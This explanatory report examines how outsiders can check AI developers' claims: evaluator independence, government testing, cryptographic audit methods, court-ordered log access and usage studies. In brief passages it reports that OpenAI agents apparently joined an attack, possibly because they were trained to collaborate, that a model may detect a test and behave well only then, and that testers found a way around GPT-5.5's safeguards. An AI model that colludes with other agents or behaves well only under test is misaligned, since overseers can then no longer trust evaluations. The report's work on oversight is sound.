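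According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its relationships with evaluators. It said that those it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

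OpenAI's reply is consistent with the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, but it is a weaker promise than "editorial independence" suggests. OpenAI had not hidden this qualification. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) notes that the principles OpenAI published on 22 September also mention the need to protect confidential information.

Anthropic's exception for new firms is harder to justify. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but the company could correct factual errors by commenting on a draft, so it doesn't need the power to approve the report.

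#### The fear of leaks to rivals

Both companies worry that embedded evaluators will leak secrets to competitors. An evaluator who spends months inside a company may learn which training methods worked and which failed. If a competitor asks for her opinion on a similar problem, she could pass this on without copying any files, perhaps unintentionally. She poses a greater risk than a visitor who sees only transcripts, and both companies may soon sell shares to the public at enormous valuations.

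Reuters reports two possible precautions. Company employees could watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Supervision would protect secrets, but staff would probably be less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem if a colleague were listening. The bar seems reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, it could exclude METR, which evaluates models from several developers and is one of the few groups with enough expertise.

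The hardest cases are those where the secret is evidence about risk. In the Hugging Face investigation, an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might have explained why so many of them joined the attack. But training methods are among the secrets companies most want to protect, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An evaluator who can't discuss training may be unable to explain why a model is dangerous.

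Some existing arrangements give evaluators access to confidential material and leave them fairly free to publish their conclusions, even unwelcome ones. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, with access to non-public documents, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was too small.

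### Who does the evaluating, and who pays

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's tasks are to test models and their safeguards and to assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

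Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. An evaluator who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid findings that would end the contract. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve some evaluators' reports, and Faculty, as a new evaluator, appears to fall into that group.

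On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR doesn't take payment for these assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The value of letting METR publish without a veto depends on how often Anthropic requires redactions and whether METR can tell readers about them.

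Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority beyond what Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that other critics object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about risks from AI.

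The social ties are a weakness, but they are hard to avoid while so few people know how to evaluate these models. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk report, which is evidence that the ties don't always stop it from being critical. The lack of authority is a more serious problem, because hiring different people would not fix it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a public authority, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

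On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. No outsider can require OpenAI to keep that pledge, and OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised only to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

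### Government testers

Evaluators who work for a government don't need a developer's money, but they may still need its cooperation. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release in 2026. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the institute found a way around the safeguards, and OpenAI then changed them. The institute couldn't verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

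This could have been an honest mistake, and OpenAI did disclose it. But an evaluator with the power to delay a release could have insisted on a working version. The public got a different set of safeguards from the one the institute had tested, and the institute had been unable to check it. Anyone who read only that a government institute had tested GPT-5.5 could easily have missed the difference.

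A developer can also refuse to take part. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September, the same month it promised to let evaluators into its offices.

Government evaluators may also come under political pressure. American evaluators work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If a government wants a company's model to succeed, or has quarrelled with the company, its evaluators need protection from their superiors as well.

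### AVERI's double-blind test of Gemini

AVERI, the research institute behind the four AI Assurance Levels, tried in 2026 to remove some of the need for trust. It tested a version of Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions and without seeing the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The two sides approved the code that would run the test. Google could hide some parts of its code, within agreed limits.
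2. The test ran in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The hardware produced a certificate of which code was running, so each side could confirm that it was the approved version.
3. AVERI's questions and Google's weights entered the enclave in encrypted form.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

Google could not train the model on the questions because it never saw them, and AVERI could not leak the weights because it never had them. This deals with two of the main reasons for distrust between developers and testers. It is less helpful for embedded evaluation, where the secrets are in documents and conversations. An enclave also doesn't prove that the weights inside it belong to the product customers use, unless someone checks this separately.

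The pilot did not settle whether such results should be published. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score for Gemini. That was reasonable for a first trial of the method, but the public learned only that such a test is possible, not whether Gemini passed.

### What a law could settle

Several governments are moving towards compulsory audits. According to MINT Research, Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 and will require audits from 2028, with a threshold of $500 million. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

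OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act in Congress (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that includes audits and embedded evaluators. In California, AB 1, proposed in December 2026, has reopened the question of outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 left out.

A law that requires an audit still leaves the terms of the audit to be decided. If the law requires only that the auditor be independent, a developer can look for the least demanding firm that qualifies.

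Companies that follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, but the companies choose the evaluators. They can skip this testing if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable when evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers unattractive terms might also find nobody. A regulator could close this gap by keeping a list of approved evaluators and assigning one when a search fails.

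Financial auditing offers a compromise on who chooses and pays the evaluator. A company listed on an American stock exchange pays its own auditor, but independent board members hire the auditor and a public body inspects audit firms. The lead partner must hand over the audit after five years, and the firm can't sell the same client many kinds of consulting. A similar consulting rule for AI evaluators would restrict what Accenture could sell to Anthropic while evaluating it.

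Pooled funding would make evaluators more independent of developers. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from one developer. A critical report could cost it 60% of its income. If five developers each paid $2 million into a fund, and the fund's managers chose who evaluated whom, no developer could punish the evaluator by withdrawing its business.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund and the government oversees. Such a body could manage the fund, but the companies might still influence its rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Government oversight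 would partly answer this objection if the overseer were also independent.

Under the EU code, developers should include evaluators' reports in what they send to the AI Office, while respecting confidentiality and letting the evaluators control publication of their findings. A law could go further by listing the only acceptable reasons for a redaction and requiring that the full text go to a regulator, who could compare it with the redacted version and overrule the company. In the Hugging Face case, only OpenAI and the investigators could compare the two versions.

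## Reasons for withholding information, and ways to check claims without publishing it

Companies give four main reasons for withholding information about AI systems. Rivals could copy their methods, thieves could steal their models, attackers could misuse what they learn, and publication could expose people whose words are in the data. These are mainly arguments against publishing. They are weaker arguments against letting a court or an auditor examine the information in confidence, or against proving a claim without showing the evidence.

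### Trade secrets

A developer may spend millions of dollars on experiments to learn that one change to its training method works. A rival could copy that change after reading a paragraph about it. If developers had to publish these findings, they would have less reason to pay for the experiments. Publication is also irreversible, because trade-secret law protects only information its owner has tried to keep secret.

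Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for a company to withhold how it builds its models, but much of what outsiders ask for is other information. A competitor can't build a better model by reading how many incidents a company had, which safety tests its model failed, or what it paid the people who labelled its data. If a competitor could use the information only to advertise against the company, secrecy protects the company's reputation more than its inventions. A rival could use a list of training sources to buy from the same suppliers, and an author could use it to sue, but only the first use is a reason to treat the list as a trade secret.

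### Openness and the race between developers

In a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an argument for secrecy based on everyone's safety rather than one company's profits. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology, but he worried about the period when developers are close to building very advanced AI.

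A leading developer that is 12 months ahead and needs six months for safety work can do that work and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to two months, it has to skip most of the work or let a rival, possibly a less careful one, overtake it. Knowing how far others have got may also be dangerous. In a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the risk of disaster rose when teams knew more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skimp on safety.

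The argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. It might instead build a more profitable product, and outsiders can't tell which without information about its conduct. So anyone who accepts secrecy about methods for Bostrom's reason should want more disclosure about safety work. Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was plausibly good in the short and long term. Secrecy also may not preserve a lead for long, because researchers often move between companies.

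### Security of the model

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't get the stolen copy back. A detailed description of the developer's network or guards would help a thief.

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Few company networks meet that requirement, so developers can fairly withhold details of their security. But a developer can say which security standard it aims to meet, whether outsiders have tried to break in, and, once it has fixed any weaknesses they found, whether they succeeded.

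### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The case for withholding is strongest when publication would give attackers a method that nobody can quickly defend against. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses are mathematical, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

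When researchers find an ordinary software flaw, the vendor can patch it and the researchers can publish the details soon afterwards. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the recommended gap between patch and publication as 30 days. A flaw in an algorithm's mathematics can't be patched this way, so everyone who uses the algorithm may have to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own systems in the first half of 2027, after speeding up the work. British organisations have until the end of 2030 to replace their highest-priority systems.

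Anthropic had been more open when disclosure posed less risk. Its July 2026 paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

#### Who confirmed the weaknesses

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Unless British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves, the two governments' confirmations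 amount to one check.

Other outsiders could verify almost nothing about the weaknesses. They can check part of the companies' response by testing whether a public website offers post-quantum encryption, but they can't see internal systems.

How much more the companies could have proved depends on the kind of attack. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack is very easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The companies could even keep the code secret and have a sceptic send them a public key, then reply with a message signed with the matching private key. But that would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it would work only if the attack is practical to run. A modest speed-up is harder to check because, even if a computer verifies a formal proof of it, an expert still has to confirm that the theorem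 means what people think it means.

Partial disclosure caused alarm and confusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. An unrelated Anthropic paper on post-quantum algorithms, published the same week, added to the confusion. System operators also couldn't tell which of their systems were affected, although Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US National Security Agency told operators of its most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods.

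Withholding the algorithms and methods still seems right, but the companies' decision to set no date for publishing them seems harder to justify. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody can check that without the dates of discovery. They were also defending their freedom to do this research against calls to restrict it, so they had an interest in how the public judged their conduct. They could have published a fingerprint of their full findings, which would have helped show later what they knew in December without revealing the findings now.

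### Private conversations and the courts

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble, and removing their names may not hide who they are. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search histories of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within a few days, reporters had identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. A developer is therefore right to refuse to publish its chat logs, and people whose details ended up in training data have a similar claim to privacy.

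A court can order a company to show withheld information to its opponents in a lawsuit without publishing it. A protective order limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it, and a judge can punish anyone who breaks it. One example is the combined copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, which covers 16 cases, according to National Law Review (2026).

#### Who saw the logs

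The dispute concerned a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample left out business and university customers. OpenAI objected that handing over the sample would violate its users' privacy, and offered to search the logs itself and produce only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

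Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang relied on: the sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order already covered the case. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* mentions an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction, which normally means a newspaper's lawyers may read the material but its reporters may not.

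The whole sample mattered because nobody can calculate a rate from the matches alone, and because it let the publishers run their own searches. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases, reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations. OpenAI says the publishers' experts also found tiny rates.

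That is 1.2 cases per million conversations, but because the count is only 24, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. At those rates, an archive of 20 billion similar conversations would contain between 15,000 and 36,000 cases. These figures would support both a statement by OpenAI that copying is very rare and a statement by a publisher that it happened thousands of times.

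The count also depends on the definition used. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's chatbot (0.7%) shared at least 16 words with the publishers' articles. By another measure, Microsoft counted 24 responses.

#### Training data, and what the public learned

The plaintiffs' lawyers also inspected training data. In a related case in California, the parties agreed that the data would be kept on a computer without internet access at OpenAI's office, and that visitors couldn't bring in recording devices. In New York, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers and experts two virtual machines to search with. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their work. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the file names and folders that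 would have shown where the newspapers' articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

The public has seen much less than the lawyers because both sides filed redacted briefs, with the full versions under seal. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) describes the publishers' allegations that OpenAI obtained a copy of the index behind Microsoft's Bing search engine and that its software stripped out copyright notices. Readers can't check these allegations against the sealed evidence. In September the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. He had not ruled when Hendrix (2026) described the case in November in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

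Companies have sought control over what evaluators report when they invite them in, whereas a company can't simply refuse an inspection ordered by a court, and its opponents in the case have every reason to search thoroughly. But the newspapers needed more than two years and expensive lawyers to get access to the logs, and a researcher studying loneliness or fraud can't use them. Inspection also depends on the company keeping its records and admitting what it has. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports the publishers' accusation that OpenAI deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools for searching its training data and ChatGPT's answers. If a judge agrees, the court can at least penalise OpenAI.

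### Commitments

Cryptographic methods can check some claims without anyone reading the secret material. The simplest is a commitment, which binds its maker to a file's contents without revealing them.

A developer can make a fingerprint of a file by hashing it, as researchers did with the images in LAION-5B. The kind used here is stricter, because changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a fingerprint of 256 ones and zeros. To cheat, a developer would need two different files with the same fingerprint. Finding them should take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

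A fingerprint can still give away a short message. If a company commits to either "pass" or "fail", anyone can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. The company prevents this by adding a long random number to the message and keeping the number secret until it reveals the answer.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using commitments for government decisions. An agency would commit to its decision rule before using it, then prove in each case that it had applied that rule. An applicant could then check that officials had not invented a rule to reject her, even if part of the rule had to stay secret, though the proof would not show whether the rule was fair.

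#### Checking that the deployed model is the audited one

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company still runs the hiring model that an auditor approved.

1. Before the audit, the developer puts the weights and settings into one file and publishes its fingerprint.
2. The auditor computes the fingerprint of the file she receives, confirms that it matches, and tests that model.
3. Six months later, the regulator goes to the data centre, takes the file from a machine that serves customers, and computes the fingerprint again.

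If the fingerprints match, the regulator has the file that the auditor tested, and the company never had to publish the weights. If they differ, the file has changed, but the fingerprint doesn't show how. The company may have retrained the model to favour one group, or only rounded the weights to make it cheaper to run. An honest developer would therefore need to commit to every version it uses, and the auditor would have to decide which versions need new tests.

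A match also doesn't prove that the company uses this file to answer customers' requests. The company could keep the approved model on the machine that the regulator inspects and send most requests elsewhere. To catch this, the regulator could send ordinary applications through the public service and run the same ones on the approved file. If another model handled 5% of requests, and its answers were recognisably different, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching at least one of its answers. Many models give slightly different answers each time, so the comparison needs fixed settings or some tolerance. Filters or instructions outside the file can also change what customers see without changing the file's fingerprint.

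### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. Someone who enters 2 and 3 can prove that the program ran correctly and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

An audit would replace the secret numbers with the model's weights:

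1. The developer and the auditor agree on a public program that runs the test and also computes the fingerprint of the weights.
2. The developer runs the program on its own computers.
3. Software converts every step of the run into equations that hold only if the computer carried out the step correctly.
4. The software condenses the equations into a short proof, encoded so that one false step would spoil nearly all of it.
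5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes far less work than repeating the run, and compares the fingerprint with the published one.

Without the fingerprint, the developer would have proved only that some model passed. The fingerprint prevents the developer from giving the auditor answers from a different model or to a different question. Goyal and colleagues' probes detected this kind of cheating poorly, even with internal access.

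Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended this to training in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). A developer publishes fingerprints of its data and weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. It can then prove, for example, whether the data contains a particular image. This would deal with the hardest problem in checking lists of training sources, which is detecting omissions. A developer that left out a source could not produce a valid proof, at least if it trained the model from scratch. But the paper demonstrates the method only on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, and the developer has to reveal the model's design.

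Proofs for large models are slow to produce. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving a test of 1,000 short questions would take more than ten days on one machine, and proving the work of an agent that runs for hours would take far longer.

#### Google's experiment

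Google tried this kind of disclosure on a real secret in March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources than people had thought. The researchers withheld the attack but published a zero-knowledge proof that they had it, because they feared that an unsupported claim could itself cause panic. Something close to that happened in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI published no proof.

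Within weeks, Trail of Bits found flaws in Google's checking program and used them to produce a valid proof of a false claim. The mathematics of the proof system had worked, but the program whose run it certified was faulty. Google fixed the code, and its scientific results still stood. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in software and the people who check it rather than in scientists' word. Outsiders could find the flaws because Google had published the program.

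The secret lasted about two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains that a French researcher worked out a similar method from the team's earlier papers. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, now favours open publication. He argues that announcing a secret draws people to the problem, that a solution is easier to find once people know it exists, and that criminals can learn from a proof whom to threaten.

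These objections apply directly to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. Both companies have revealed that there is something to discover, so their secrecy probably does little more than allow time to replace the old algorithms. The objections matter less for AI audits, because a proof that a hiring model passed a fairness test doesn't reveal that a valuable technique exists and would prompt hardly anyone to try to reconstruct the model.

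### Secure enclaves

A faster alternative is a secure enclave, the sealed part of a computer that AVERI used to test Gemini. The chip certifies which code is running by computing a fingerprint of the code and signing it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. After the developer and the auditor both check this certificate, they send in the keys that decrypt the weights and the test questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results they agreed to release.

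*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 in this way. The slowdown from using an enclave can be small. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested this protection on Nvidia's H100 processors and found that most requests to a language model took less than 7% longer with it turned on.

This speed depends on trusting the chip and its maker. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. Anyone with such a key could sign a false certificate. This is a serious problem if the developer owns the machine, so an audit would be safer in a data centre that neither side controls.

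The December discoveries may also affect the signatures on enclave certificates and many short zero-knowledge proofs, which depend on the same broad families of mathematics as the internet's older cryptography. Until someone names the affected algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether any of these tools need replacing too.

### A valid proof of a poor test

Developers can use commitments, proofs and enclaves to show that a particular program ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, but not that the program was worth running. For example, a developer could prove that its hiring model passed a fairness test that used only English CVs from people with university degrees. An applicant who left school at 16 and writes in Spanish would learn nothing from this proof about her own chances. Running a test inside an enclave also doesn't stop a model from detecting the test and behaving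 well only for that reason.

Someone still has to choose the questions, decide what counts as failure, and notice which tests nobody ran. Keeping the questions secret, as Gray Swan does, stops developers from training for them but makes them hard for other experts to judge. As a compromise, the auditor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of her questions before the test, then publish the questions themselves once she has replaced them. Critics could then judge the old test and use the fingerprint to check that she had not rewritten it after seeing the results.

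## Research on the effects of AI on society

Researchers who study the effects of AI on society need to know who uses a system, for what, how much, and what happens to them afterwards. A good test can establish that a chatbot answers questions about depression safely, but not how many depressed people talk to it, how often, or whether they are better or worse off a year later. A developer's logs contain a good deal about what people ask for and how often, less about who they are, and almost nothing about their lives after they use the system.

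Some questions about how people use AI are very hard to answer without logs, because sending prompts to a model doesn't reveal what other people ask it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from one week. In about 0.01% of the American conversations, people asked whom or what to vote for. Even 0.01% of all 250,000 would be only 25 conversations, so the estimate depends on very few cases. The analysis also doesn't show whether anyone took the advice.

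### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message by topic, by purpose and by whether it seemed to concern paid work. Nobody on the team read the messages. To relate use to people's jobs, the researchers used outside data on about 130,000 users, which they could query only through a "clean room", a shared computer system that gave no results for groups of fewer than 100 people.

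By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Over the whole period, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 4.2% were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection.

Emotional use of ChatGPT can be important even though it accounts for only 1.9% of messages. People were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million. The figure also doesn't measure the share of people who use ChatGPT this way. Someone who asks for a recipe every evening and for help once, on the night her marriage ends, adds almost nothing to it. It may also leave out some messages about anxiety, because advice on health and self-care counts as "practical guidance".

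The sample leaves out business and university accounts, people who use ChatGPT without logging in, people who say they are under 18, people who refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, closed or banned accounts, and deleted conversations. Most of these exclusions protect privacy. But a researcher studying loneliness would particularly want data on teenagers and on conversations so private that people deleted them.

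Outsiders can't rerun the analysis on ChatGPT's data. The files released with the paper contain classifications of 100,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot agreed to share. Outsiders can use these to check how well the classification works, but not whether the 1.9% figure is right.

OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly under the name Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026, and *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) invites other researchers to reuse and adapt the tables, which contain percentages and rankings, not messages. For the first release, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month and added random noise to the counts so that nobody could learn much about any one message from the results. The noise has little effect on a worldwide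 total but matters more for one topic in one American state, where the sample is much smaller. An October release, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), added data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, which economists can compare with national statistics.

Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the share of requests concerning work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2%. The fall may partly reflect gaps in the data rather than less interest in using AI at work. Signals, the source of the data, covers only accounts that individuals manage and leaves out Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, their work requests disappear from the data, while personal requests, such as those for recipes, remain. Coding help is down to 4.6% of requests, according to Rijo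 (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, but many programmers now use separate tools. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

### Anthropic's Economic Index

For its Economic Index, Anthropic has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer set questions about each one, such as whether it concerns work. For the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) took a small sample every day instead of sampling a single week, which made daily and hourly patterns visible. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. People ask for recipes most often around 6 p.m. and for advice on sleep around 5 a.m. Explanations are the most common product of a conversation (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%).

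The index can't identify a user's job. Anthropic matches each task to the occupation that usually performs it, so a teacher who asks for help with a contract may look like a lawyer. The index also covers software built on Claude only when its requests go directly to Anthropic, not through another company's cloud service. As with Signals, outsiders get tables instead of conversations, and these are collected publicly in Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025). Anyone can regroup the categories in the tables, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Claude put a conversation in the right one.

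In April 2026 Anthropic also began to survey its users, which gives slightly more information about what happens to people after they use Claude. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. The people who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job.

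That could mean delegating work to AI is good for people's careers, or enthusiasts may both delegate more and hope for more. Anthropic says it can't entirely rule out the second explanation. The sample is also a poor guide to workers in general, because about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, so a translator who lost her work to AI and stopped using it would not appear.

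### How much an exclusion can hide

Suppose a developer's data cover 60% of conversations with its chatbot, and 10% of those seek emotional support. Outsiders know nothing about the other 40%. If none of those conversations seek support, the share of all conversations that do is 0.6 × 10% = 6%. If all of them do, it is 6% + 40% = 46%. The data alone can't narrow this range, because a larger sample only gives a more precise figure for the same 60%.

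Both extremes are unlikely, and a researcher can narrow the range by making an assumption. If between 5% and 20% of the missing conversations seek support, the true share is between 8% and 14%. But then readers need to know where the 5% and 20% came from.

Better coverage helps much more. If the data covered 95% of use, the range would be 9.5% to 14.5% without any assumption about the rest. Developers could therefore make their studies considerably more useful by publishing how much use each exclusion removes. Chatterji and colleagues clearly list what they left out, but they describe the size of one large group, people who weren't logged in, only as a minority of users.

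### The Partnership on AI's review

Most developers publish much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose founders include several large technology companies, reviewed what 13 developers had made public about the effects of their models. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists them: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The reviewers read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They looked for four practices, divided into 19 smaller processes, and rated the leading companies on each practice separately from the rest.

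| Practice | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two entries because Partnership on AI's summary contains two versions of the table, which differ on how well the rest of the field shares usage information. The ratings are broad enough that this makes little difference, but it is a reason not to rely on any single rating. Several of the companies under review also helped found the organisation, which could make it lenient towards them.

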